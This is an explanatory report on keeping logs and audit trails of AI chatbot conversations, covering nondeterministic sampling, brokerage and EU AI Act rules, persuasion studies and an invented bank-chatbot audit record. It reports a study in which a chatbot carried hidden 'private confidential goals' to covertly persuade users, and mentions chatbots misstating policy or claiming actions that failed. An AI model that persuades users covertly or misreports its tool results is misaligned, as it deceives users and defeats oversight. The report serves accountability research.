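# Record-keeping and audit trails for dynamically generated AI communications

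## Why a generated conversation leaves nothing fixed to inspect

Record-keeping for AI communications means saving what AI systems write or say to people, with enough context that regulators, courts, auditors, researchers and sometimes the person who had the conversation can check it later. Until recently, they could mostly rely on fixed artifacts, which are single finished texts, images or recordings that everyone in an audience received and that an inspector can examine afterwards. A regulator who doubts a claim in a printed leaflet can read the leaflet. One copy of a television advertisement is enough because every viewer saw the same thing.

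A chatbot that has spoken to 100,000 people has produced 100,000 texts, most of which had one reader. An inspector who reads one learns little about the others, and the organisation that runs the chatbot may have kept all of them, a few, or none.

Such a chatbot usually involves two organisations, and each holds part of the evidence. The provider, such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, develops the AI system and offers it to others. The deployer, such as a bank with a chatbot on its website, uses the system to communicate with people. The deployer typically writes the chatbot's instructions and may store the conversations, while the provider knows which model was running. A company that offers its own chatbot directly to the public is both provider and deployer.

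### How a reply comes about

Most current chatbots run on a language model, a program that writes one token at a time, a token being a unit of text on average a little shorter than an English word. For each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token partly at random, adds it to the text and starts again. Engineers call the draw token sampling. The most common method has a setting, the temperature $T$. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, then, in the formula from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), the probability of drawing it is

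$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the next token can be one of only two, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of $T=1$, the higher-scoring token is chosen 73% of the time, at $T=0.7$ 81% of the time, and at $T=0.1$ almost always. At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. Small chances of divergence compound over a long reply because each token becomes part of the input for the next. If two runs had a 97% chance of agreeing at each step, they would have about one chance in 9,300 of agreeing on all 300 tokens of a medium-length answer.

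The scores depend on the version of the model and on all the text that the deployer's software feeds into it. That text usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the deployer or provider that the user does not normally see. The conversation so far comes next, along with notes from earlier conversations in some products. Many systems also search the web or a company's files and add what they find to the input. The model may therefore compute quite different scores for two customers who type the same question on the same afternoon.

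An inspector who tries to recover a reply by asking the question again lacks most of the input. Even with all of it, random sampling can produce a different reply. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) put identical prompts to two small, older models twenty or thirty times each and counted the distinct texts. At temperature 0.7, the distinct texts amounted to 99% of the runs. At temperature 0, the figures were 24% for one model and 9% for the other, and swapping a few synonyms into the prompts raised them to 57% and 27%. The count treats any change of wording as a new text, so replies counted as distinct will often have meant the same thing.

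A model's output can still vary at temperature 0, even though the choice of each token is no longer random. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that computers round their sums, so the result depends slightly on the order of addition. Servers process requests in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, changes that order. The lab sent one model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 responses were identical, but the server ran more slowly.

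Whoever controls the servers can, with effort, repeat a reply exactly, but this is much harder for an outsider. OpenAI's GPT-5 did not let users set the temperature, according to *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025). Providers may also replace a model with a new version without announcing it or changing the name, which *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) lists among the causes of drifting replies. Changing the number or version of the processors can also alter replies significantly, as experiments in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed. Anyone who replays a logged conversation to check the log faces the same difficulties.

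### Four questions an inspector might ask

How much this matters depends on what the inspector wants to know. There are at least four different questions, and different people ask them.

1. What did one particular person receive from the system? Courts ask this, and so do users in a dispute.
2. How does the system behave across all its users? Regulators and researchers ask this.
3. What did the deployer or provider instruct the system to do? This is mainly an auditor's question.
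4. Did a given text come from this system? A user who receives an unexplained message may ask this, or a court that has to decide who is responsible for it.

The Canadian small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2024) depended on what a chatbot had told one customer. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that the discount could be claimed within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy page ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt had taken a screenshot of the reply, which nobody disputed. Without it, Moffatt would have had to rely on whatever the airline had chosen to keep. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so it is unclear whether a language model or a fixed script produced the reply. The airline had also noted the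 problem in order to update the chatbot, so a later visitor asking the same question might well have got a different answer. The tribunal held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for any other page of its website and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars.

Questions about behaviour across users need many conversations, and the exact wording of each matters less. Before the Dutch election of October 2025, the country's data protection authority gave four chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice (Euronews, 2025). One of the same two parties came first in more than 56% of cases, and for one chatbot in more than 80%, according to the University of Amsterdam (2025). No single voter could have seen that pattern from one recommendation. Random variation is a smaller obstacle here because the inspector can repeat a request and count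 the replies, but the inspector can still miss rare ones. An inspector who sent the Feynman request to that server a hundred times would have had about a 45% chance of never getting the "New York City" version.

Like the Dutch authority, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) worked with invented users. For *Spontaneous Persuasion*, they simulated 6,000 conversations with five models on everyday topics and had another model label the persuasive techniques in the replies. They found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of people's comments on the same topics. Giving logical reasons counted as a technique and alone accounts for 69% of the replies, so the near-total figure is better evidence of an argumentative style than of manipulation. The researchers did not have the replies that real people had received from the same chatbots, which remained with the companies.

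A chatbot's instructions are harder to inspect from outside. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) starts from this episode. Users could see that something had gone wrong, but they could not tell from the replies alone whether somebody had edited the system prompt or altered the model in training.

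### How far a conversation can move people

This matters mainly if chatbots affect the people who use them. Two large experiments from 2026 measured that effect and got rather different results.

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had cash incentives and about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. In the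 fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence over a control conversation, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 7 pence.

The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had since had extra coaching. These limits also cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Whether participants felt their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of claims that were false, which is a reason not to leave the checking to the audience.

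*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with campaign advertisements in two survey experiments with 19,145 people and found the chatbots more persuasive. Anyone can watch an advertisement again, but Hackenburg and colleagues published only 24 example transcripts of their chatbot conversations. They withheld the rest because transcripts often contain personal data and because others could use them to train persuasive models. Among their participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

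These participants had agreed to discuss a political question. Velez and colleagues tested what many people fear more, a chatbot that quietly pushes a view during ordinary use. They built their own chatbot platform, recruited registered voters in three American states, and let them use it for four weeks. They then randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For eight weeks, one group used a version with a hidden addition to its system prompt, headed "Private confidential goals", that directed the model to argue against the user's existing view on universal basic income, a regular unconditional payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

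The eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no version of the policy question, and the margin of error on that 1-point estimate includes zero. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

This is strong evidence against the idea that a company could easily steer its users in secret. The researchers helped the covert version by picking a topic on which few people have settled views and tuning the instruction on real conversations. When exposure proved low after five weeks, they added economics stories and suggested topics to the platform. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. For people who did receive the arguments, the researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 standard deviations,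 about a fifth of the open conversation's effect. Users rated the chatbot as somewhat more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

The researchers acknowledge most of the result's limits. The instruction was restrained, it was given in the system prompt rather than through training, and participants knew they might see persuasive material. A one-point shift could still matter in a close election. But the finding changes the order of concerns. The better-supported worries are chatbots that argue openly and at length, and chatbots that give people wrong information that they then act on, as Air Canada's did.

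The experiment is also a good test of inspection because its hidden instruction is public. An inspector drawing conversations at random from the covert group would have read about 29 to find one that mentioned basic income. That conversation would typically have contained about 50 words on the subject, which would have seemed harmless on their own. Because the chatbot argued against whatever each user believed, the pooled conversations would have contained arguments on both sides. Asking the chatbot might not have helped either, because the platform's default model kept its instructions confidential in the researchers' simulations. Anyone who read the system prompt would have quickly understood the scheme, but the prompt would not have shown what any one user read. The researchers had a second model look for clumsy insertions, and when it found one in the closing paragraph of a reply, the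 software dropped that paragraph before the user saw it. A log of the first model's raw output would therefore not have matched what those users read.

### Four approaches

Regulators, companies and researchers have four main approaches, each better suited to some of the four questions than to others. Logging automatically records each prompt and reply, and an audit trail links that log to versions, settings and approvals, so that an organisation can reconstruct "what changed, when, and who authorized it" (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, 2026). Watermarking places a hidden statistical pattern in a text as the model generates it, so that a detector can later recognise where the text came from. Public libraries for chatbots would show the public what instructions a system runs on, much as ad libraries let people search advertisements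 and see their sponsors, spending and audiences. Privacy-preserving audit computes facts about a large body of conversations, such as how often a topic comes up, without exposing what any one person wrote.

Anthropic has already done a count of this last kind on 250,000 American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and Velez and colleagues cite its finding that about 0.51% concerned elections or voting. Such a count is possible only if someone has decided beforehand which conversations to keep, and the same is true of a log that has to serve as evidence in court.

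## Deciding which conversations must be kept

Neither the United States nor the European Union has a general law requiring organisations to keep records of what their chatbots tell people. Existing duties apply to particular trades and purposes, and regulators wrote many of them with letters, leaflets and telephone scripts in mind. An organisation that runs a chatbot must therefore classify its messages to know which to keep. For example, a sentence about retirement funds is a business record if a stockbroker's chatbot writes it, but may have no legal status if a general assistant does.

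American brokerage is the most detailed example of the problem. Brokers have had federal record-keeping rules since 1935, and their regulators have already published guidance on chatbots.

### What a broker has to keep

The rules come from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA.

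SEC Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must create, and Rule 17a-4 sets out how long the firm must preserve them. The important clause for chatbots is 17a-4(b)(4), which appears under *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations. A broker must keep the originals of communications it receives and copies of those it sends, if they relate to its "business as such", for at least three years, the first two in an easily accessible place. The clause expressly covers every message subject to FINRA's rules on communications with the public. It applies regardless of who or what composed the message, so an investor's questions to a broker's chatbot are communications received and the replies are communications sent.

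The period is longer if the chatbot gives advice. Under Rule 17a-3(a)(35), a broker that recommends a security or strategy to a retail customer must record the information it collected from and gave to that customer under Regulation Best Interest, the SEC's standard of conduct for such recommendations. FINRA has confirmed that the regulation applies when the recommendation comes from an AI system. The broker must keep these records for six years from the date of the information or the closing of the account, whichever is earlier. One chat can therefore contain a question about opening hours that must be kept for three years and a suggestion to buy a bond fund that must be kept for six. FINRA's *4511. General Requirements* sets a default of six years for FINRA records with no specified period. A firm that cannot reliably separate advice from small talk will find it simplest to keep everything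 for the longest period, although this is worse for customers' privacy.

FINRA published its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). The report's chapter *Communications with the Public* advises firms that use generative AI in investor chatbots to supervise and retain those communications and to retain the chat sessions. The advice appears under "Effective Practices" and refers back to existing law, so it creates no new duty. A firm that deletes its chats risks breaking Rule 17a-4 regardless of the report.

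FINRA's *GenAI*, the report's chapter on the technology itself, is even less strict. It suggests that monitoring "may include" storing prompt and output logs and tracking which model version a firm used and when. The conversation is a mandatory record, but Rule 17a-4 does not mention the system prompt or model version behind it, so a broker could keep every chat and still be unable to show an auditor what it had told the chatbot to do. A regulator might argue that a system prompt belongs with a firm's compliance and supervisory manuals, which the firm must keep, with every revision, until three years after it stops using them. But that clause describes manuals for supervising "each natural person" at the firm, which fits instructions to a machine poorly.

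FINRA published its 2027 report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of member firms now tell FINRA they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026). For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, FINRA's suggestions include detailed activity logs. In July 2026, a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology suppliers noted that neither the SEC nor FINRA had written a retention rule specific to AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026).

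### Twenty-five readers

FINRA requires firms to keep a broker's chats and also to supervise what they send, which is harder. How they must supervise a message depends on how many people receive it.

FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* classifies a written message as correspondence if a firm distributes it or makes it available to 25 or fewer retail investors within any 30 days, and as a retail communication if the number is higher. Retail investors are, roughly, ordinary people as opposed to institutions, and messages that go only to institutions have their own category. Every message must be fair and balanced, but the categories differ mainly in who must review a message before it is used. A registered principal, a supervisor with the right FINRA qualification, must approve a retail communication before the firm uses it. Under Rule 3110, FINRA's general rule on supervision, a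 firm may check correspondence after sending it if the firm has suitable written procedures, trains its staff and follows up.

That division makes sense for fixed documents. A leaflet for 50,000 people can do wide harm, but one reading is enough to check it. A letter to one client can mislead only that client. A chatbot can reach as many people as the leaflet, but one reading can't check everything it might say. When asked about this in May 2024, FINRA pointed to the nature of the messages and the number of people who receive them, but a firm still has to decide what to count.

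One way to classify chatbot replies is to count how many investors receive each one. According to Rumberger's *FINRA Reminds Financial Firms How AI Use Poses Significant Risks*, a law firm's note on the rules, one investor's exchange with a chatbot is probably correspondence, while standard answers that reach more than 25 investors are retail communications. Counting works for older chatbots that pick from prepared answers, but it does not suit a language model, which can word the same answer in many ways. If 1,000 investors had received Thinking Machines Lab's 80 versions of a model's answer about Richard Feynman, the average version would have reached 12 or 13 people, well under the limit, although all 1,000 would have read the same opening.

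Counting claims instead of wordings would be closer to the purpose of the rule. If a broker's chatbot talks to 10,000 investors a month, any claim it makes to more than 0.25% of them reaches more than 25 people. But the firm can discover this only by searching past conversations, and the principal's approval was due before the first of them.

Or it could treat the whole chatbot as the thing made available to the public. A principal would then have to approve it in advance, and could read the system prompt and some test conversations, but not the replies that investors will receive. A retail communication needs no prior approval if it makes no recommendation and promotes none of the firm's products, so a conversation can begin to need approval halfway through, when the investor goes from asking what a bond is to asking which one to buy.

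In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026), FINRA acknowledged that prior approval is hard to apply to AI-generated messages, partly because of their speed and volume, and partly because the right standard depends on how many people receive a message and what it recommends. It proposed to let each firm decide, through written procedures, which kinds of retail communication need approval before use. Firms would weigh factors such as the product's complexity and whether the message seems tailored to one person, and would have to keep evidence that they had followed their procedures. FINRA took comments until 11 September 2026.

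The notice also has figures that help in judging the proposal. Firms must file some retail communications with FINRA, and a principal must approve each one before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 4,501 communications that firms had filed before use and found that 24% broke the rules. They also reviewed 172,898 filed after use, of which 10% broke the rules. These are not typical messages, since new firms and riskier products have to file more, and 69% of the filings from firms in their first year broke the rules. Even so, a principal's approval clearly did not guarantee compliance. A chatbot that held 10,000 conversations a day would pass the three-year total of reviewed communications in 18 days.

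So the case for dropping universal prior approval is good, but it makes saved conversations more important, because they become the main evidence of what investors read. FINRA expects no material loss of protection, since the content standards would stay the same and firms would still be responsible for meeting them. That will be true only if somebody checks the messages afterwards. In its 2026 report, FINRA faulted some firms for reviewing electronic messages without adequate samples or targeted keyword searches.

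Whether a message is a retail communication or correspondence matters less for retention than for supervision, because firms must keep both for three years. The category mostly affects which details they must record with the message. For a retail communication, the firm must keep the dates of first and last use and the name of the principal who approved it or, if no principal did, of the person who prepared or distributed it. For correspondence, Rule 3110's supplementary material requires records that identify who prepared and who reviewed each outgoing message. Because nobody prepares a chatbot's reply in that sense, the most useful name to record is probably that of the person who approved the system prompt and model version in use at the time. A firm can supply that name only if it has an audit trail.

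FINRA has also asked firms how difficult it is to keep automatic factual messages such as account balances, price alerts and order updates. If it relaxes the rules for these, firms will have to decide whether the relaxed rules also cover an answer that a model writes when a customer asks a chatbot for a balance.

### An employee's own prompts

It is unsettled whether the questions a broker's staff put to an AI system, which customers never see, are also records. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft the firm's procedure for reviewing its employees' trades. The firm adopts the draft, which turns out to lack key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The procedure is certainly a record, but the prompts and replies used to draft it are gone.

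There are three arguments that the firm did nothing wrong in losing them. First, a prompt is a command to software, like a search query or a spreadsheet formula, whereas communication takes place between people. Second, the firm's "business as such" is trading securities, which does not include drafting a compliance procedure. Third, the rule mentions only one kind of one-sided document, inter-office memoranda, which suggests its drafters meant to exclude others.

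Several arguments favor keeping a firm's exchanges with a chatbot. Diamond and Sheridan note that a prompt goes to an outside company whose staff may read it. They also cite a New York federal court's finding in February 2026 that documents from an AI system were not privileged. FINRA already treats chatbot messages to investors as communications, and an exchange with a chatbot looks and works like a conversation. Most importantly, the exchange would show an investigator how the firm arrived at its procedure and what shortcuts it took, and record-keeping rules exist to preserve that kind of evidence.

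Some of these arguments are much weaker than others. The "business as such" argument has already failed once in a similar setting, when Arete Wealth Management argued that text messages about compliance matters fell outside the rule and a federal court in Illinois rejected the argument in February 2026. The mention of memoranda begins with the word "including", which lawyers usually read as introducing examples. The argument about the AI company's staff is weak because it would make an online spreadsheet a communication while exempting a model on the firm's own servers. FINRA's guidance on investor chatbots does not help either, because an investor is at the other end of those messages. The remaining question is whether a prompt is more like a search or a memo to a colleague, and that surely varies. Asking what a word means is a search, while describing a client's finances and asking for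 a draft recommendation is very close to a memo.

Neither regulator has settled which AI conversations firms must keep. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, describes firms moving towards treating AI interactions as records, and advises them to do so by default wherever customer information is involved. Diamond and Sheridan doubt that the SEC's present leadership would impose large penalties over missing prompts, but note that the SEC under an earlier chair, Gary Gensler, brought a series of high-profile cases over staff messages on unapproved channels. They recommend that cautious firms restrict staff to approved systems that save both prompts and responses.

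### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act bases its logging rules on what a system is for. The rules, in Articles 12, 19 and 26(6), apply only to high-risk systems. Such systems include AI in products that EU law already regulates for safety, such as medical devices, and systems for uses listed in an annex to the Act, among them recruitment, marking exams, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits, policing and the courts.

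Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These include events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the deployer monitor it in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of the deployer. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other financial institutions keep these logs among the documents that financial law already requires.

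Article 12 requires logs of events, which does not necessarily mean keeping a transcript. Its only itemised list of what to log is for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. That list covers when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. A chatbot that interviews job applicants would have to log something about each interview, but the Act does not settle whether that includes the applicant's answers word for word, and it leaves much of the detail to technical standards.

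Six months is also a short time to keep records that may be needed in a dispute. Jake Moffatt consulted Air Canada's chatbot in November 2022, and the tribunal ruled in February 2024. A log kept only for the minimum period could have been deleted long before the ruling.

None of this is in force yet. The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, they moved the start from August 2027 to August 2028.

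Even then, most chatbots will fall outside the high-risk rules. Shop assistants, airline help desks, companions and general assistants are not on the list, and a listed system can still be exempt if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The provider of a chatbot outside the high-risk class may have to tell people that they are talking to an AI, under Article 50, but need not keep a record of the conversation. Classification depends on what the provider intended the system for, and the annex covers systems intended to influence an election or the way people vote. The four chatbots that the Dutch data protection authority asked for voting advice in 2025 would probably not qualify, because people use them for many purposes, although their advice may affect a voter just as much as a campaign's own tool.

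### Telephone scripts and officials' prompts

The US Telemarketing Sales Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces, covers telephone sales in many trades. Since amendments in 2024, sellers and telemarketers must keep a copy of each "substantially different" script and each unique prerecorded message for five years. They must also keep a record of every call, with the numbers, time, length, product, outcome, and the script or message used. They don't have to make audio recordings of ordinary calls. That is reasonable when a person reads from a script or plays a recording, because the fixed text shows fairly well what the customer heard.

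An AI caller that composes its own sentences works from neither a script nor a recording. A seller could file the system prompt as the script, but that would show the FTC what the seller wanted the system to say, not what it said. The seller could instead keep a transcript of each substantially different pitch, which would fit the rule's wording quite well, but it would need transcripts of every call to know which pitches were substantially different. The rule does not settle which record is required. Until the FTC does, a seller can reasonably argue that keeping the system prompt is enough, however many calls the system makes.

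Public-records law covers more than communications, so the brokers' argument about what counts as one does not arise. Under the US Federal Records Act, a record is recorded information in any form that an agency makes or receives in the course of public business and that is worth keeping as evidence of what the agency did. An official's prompt can meet that definition, just as a letter can. State laws are often broader. Washington State's covers any writing about the conduct of government that an agency prepares, owns, uses or retains, and in 2025 reporters used it to obtain thousands of pages of ChatGPT conversations from officials in the cities of Everett and Bellingham. In Britain that year, New Scientist magazine used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, who had asked, among other things, which podcasts he should appear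 on.

These laws show that a legal definition of a record can cover prompts without mentioning AI, if it depends on the purpose of a writing and not on whether two people are involved. But the laws have gaps. US federal officials who do public business on a personal messaging account must copy the messages to an official account within 20 days, but the statute defines those messages as communication "between individuals". An official's exchange with a chatbot on a personal account could therefore be a record that the official has no clear duty to copy. Agencies may also discard short-lived working material quickly. And the laws apply only to government, so they don't cover what companies' chatbots tell the public.

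### Companion chatbots

California's 2025 law on companion chatbots is one of the few that apply to personal conversations. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but not bots that only do customer service. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous calendar year. The reports must also describe the operators' procedures for responding to suicidal thoughts, and must not include information that identifies users.

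An operator has to log its referrals to produce that number, but it does not have to keep the conversations. The count also leaves out users whom the system should have referred but did not. A rise from 1,000 referrals to 2,000 could result from better detection, more users or more distress. New York also has a law on AI companions, which requires a procedure for users in crisis and regular reminders that the companion is not human, but it does not require such a report.

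### Four systems classified

Suppose that four AI systems each have one conversation with the same American. A broker's chatbot recommends a bond fund. A retailer's website chatbot promises a refund. A political campaign's AI voice calls to argue for a candidate. A general assistant, asked which candidate would be better for savers, argues for the same one. The table gives the legal position of each system in the United States, and that of a similar system under the AI Act's logging articles.

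| System | Words that must survive in the US | AI Act logs from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Broker's chatbot | Both sides of the chat, for three years; information given with the recommendation, for six | None, though EU financial law has its own record-keeping rules |
| Retailer's website chatbot | None | None |
| Campaign's AI caller | None | Yes, for at least six months |
| General assistant | None | None |

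The retailer does not have to keep a record of the conversation because it took place on a website. If its AI had telephoned to sell something, the Telemarketing Sales Rule would have required a record of the call, though perhaps not of what was said. The customer's best evidence of the promised refund is a screenshot, as it was for Moffatt.

The Telemarketing Sales Rule does not apply to the campaign's caller because it covers calls that sell goods or services or ask for charitable gifts, not calls that ask for votes. Federal law does require consent before an artificial voice calls a mobile phone, and the Federal Communications Commission confirmed in February 2024 that this includes AI-generated voices, so a prudent campaign will keep proof of consent. Campaign-finance law also requires a record of what the campaign paid for the calls. Neither record would show what argument the voter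 heard. In the EU, the same system would be high-risk because its purpose is to influence votes, but its logs might still not amount to a transcript.

The general assistant may have made the same argument as the caller, in the same words, to far more people. Nobody designed it to influence elections, it sold nothing, and it isn't part of a regulated trade. If its provider counts as a companion operator in California, a crisis referral might be counted in an annual total. Apart from that, no rule considered here requires the provider to keep anything the assistant wrote.

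## What to record about each conversation

A broker that keeps both sides of every chat has met its main record-keeping duty, but it may still be unable to explain any of the replies. The transcript doesn't include the instructions the model was given, the version of the model that wrote the replies, or who approved that version to talk to customers.

Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented bank that launches BankGPT, a chatbot for mortgage questions. The bank fine-tunes (further trains) a provider's model on old customer-service transcripts and its own mortgage policies. BankGPT may explain products, estimate what a customer can afford and pass people on to staff, but only loan officers can approve loans. Months later, a customer complains. The customer had followed the chatbot's guidance, but the bank's underwriters, who assess the risk of each loan, judged the recommended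 mortgage unsuitable for the customer's income and risk profile.

With a full transcript, the bank's investigators could confirm that the chatbot made the recommendation, but they still would not know whether it was supposed to recommend mortgages at all, whether an engineer had changed its instructions the week before, or how many other customers had talked to the same version. The researchers note that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

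### The fields

A useful log has an entry for every reply, with about ten fields.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Time | When did the customer get the reply, and which settings were in force? |
| Conversation and turn identifiers | Which exchange does the reply belong to, and which message does it follow? |
| Exact model version | Which model wrote it? |
| System prompt version | What had the deployer told the model to do? |
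| Sampling settings | How much could the reply vary by chance? |
| Retrieved documents | What information did the software add to the input? |
| Tool calls | What did the system look up, calculate or carry out? |
| Filters triggered | Did another program block or change the reply? |
| Text shown | What did the customer read? |
| Human interventions | Did a member of staff write, edit or approve any of it? |

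A court that wants to know only what one customer read needs the text shown, the time and the identifiers. An auditor needs most of the other fields too. The version fields also let a regulator who studies many conversations compare the replies before and after a change.

The model name in the contract is often too vague for the log, because providers commonly offer a general name that points to the newest version, alongside dated names for fixed versions. BankGPT needs two model entries, one for the provider's model and one for the bank's fine-tuned copy. Many deployers build the system prompt from a template, adding the customer's name or account type, so the log needs both the template's version and the details filled in.

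The field for retrieved documents should hold a copy of the retrieved text as well as a link, because the linked page may change. If Air Canada's chatbot had been a language model reading the airline's policy page, a saved copy of the passage would have shown whether the model misread a correct rule or repeated a wrong one. The airline would then know whether to fix the chatbot or the page. This field should also include any notes that a product carries over from a customer's earlier conversations.

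A tool call is a model's request to another program, such as a calculator or a booking system. The log should include both the request and the result, because a chatbot can say it cancelled a payment when the payment system rejected the request. The log should also include every filter that ran, even if it took no action. Otherwise, an investigator cannot tell a filter that found no problem from one that was switched off.

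The text shown can differ from the model's output. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the software sometimes dropped a reply's last paragraph. Many chatbots also display words while the model is still generating the reply. If a filter then withdraws the reply, the customer may already have read part of it, so the log should record how much had appeared.

Records of human interventions matter most where staff are supposed to check the AI's output. In a second invented case from Ojewale and colleagues, a clinic's AI system called NoteAssist drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans for doctors to correct. A safety office later finds that patients with abnormal test results waited too long for follow-up. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts almost unchanged. If the clinic kept only the final notes, nobody could tell whether the system left out a follow-up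 or a doctor deleted it.

### Approvals, waivers and technical events

Several of these fields only refer to records kept elsewhere. An entry such as "system prompt version 15" is useless unless the bank has kept version 15 and knows who approved it. Ojewale and colleagues therefore want the trail to start long before the first conversation. It would cover the original model's data and training, the deployer's choice of that model, its adaptation and testing, its deployment, and its daily operation, including incidents and repairs. Adaptation includes changes that involve no training, so each new prompt, search index, tool or safety rule would get a version, a date and a responsible person.

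Their main addition to ordinary engineering logs is that human decisions go into the same sequence as technical events. They define three kinds of decision:

- An approval authorises something, such as a dataset, a model version or a wider release.
- A risk waiver permits a departure from the usual controls, for a limited time or purpose.
- An attestation is a signed-off statement of fact, for example that testing is complete.

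Each approval record includes who made the decision, why, what it applies to, any conditions, and the supporting documents. An auditor can then see at once whether a change came before or after the approval meant to cover it.

The system has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs attached to the bank's existing tools send an event when, for example, a training run ends or a setting changes, and staff enter their decisions through a form that prompts for the reasons. The store layer appends each event to a single sequence and links it to the previous one with a hash, which makes later edits detectable. The use layer lets auditors check those links, retrieve everything about one deployment, compare two approved versions, and export the evidence. The system can also log each export as an event, which records who looked at what.

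Every event has the same short list of fields, including the time, the person or system responsible, the type of event, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment. The list has no field for a conversation. For privacy and scale, the researchers prefer to log hashes and redacted summaries of requests and replies, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access. A hash can confirm that a copy of a reply is genuine, but nobody can recover the reply from it. The bank therefore needs a conversation log as well as the trail, and a shared identifier to link them. The researchers allow sector-specific extensions to the list, such as a rule that every deployment must have an approval on file before it goes ahead, and a conversation identifier would be an obvious one for chatbots.

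The evidence that this works is limited. The researchers wrote a small open-source library that plugs into common training and web-server software, which is reasonable evidence that capturing the events takes little code. They leave to future research how auditors use such a trail and whether having one changes anyone's behaviour. Even if a form requires a reason for a waiver, for example, staff may enter "urgent" every time.

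### A record that would settle the complaint

The entries below add invented details to the BankGPT story. The first group comes from the conversation log and the second from the audit trail.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| **Conversation log** | |
| Time | 12 March 2026, 14:07:31 UTC |
| Conversation and turn | 88412, turn 6, follows turn 5 |
| Deployment | Mortgage assistant, bank website |
| Model | BankGPT 7, fine-tuned from the provider's release of 4 November 2025 |
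| System prompt | Version 15 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3 |
| Retrieved documents | Adjustable-rate mortgage rules, edition 4: household income of at least $90,000 |
| Tool calls | Affordability calculator. Income entered: $58,000. Result: loan of up to $210,000 |
| Filters | Advice filter 3 ran, took no action |
| Text shown | "With your income, our adjustable-rate mortgage is the best choice for you." |
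| Human interventions | None |
| **Audit trail** | |
| 2 February 2026 | Approval by the model risk committee of BankGPT 7 with system prompt 14. Scope: explain products, estimate affordability, refer to staff. Condition: no product recommendations |
| 10 March 2026 | Configuration change by the on-call engineer: system prompt 15 replaces 14. Reason: "answers too vague" |

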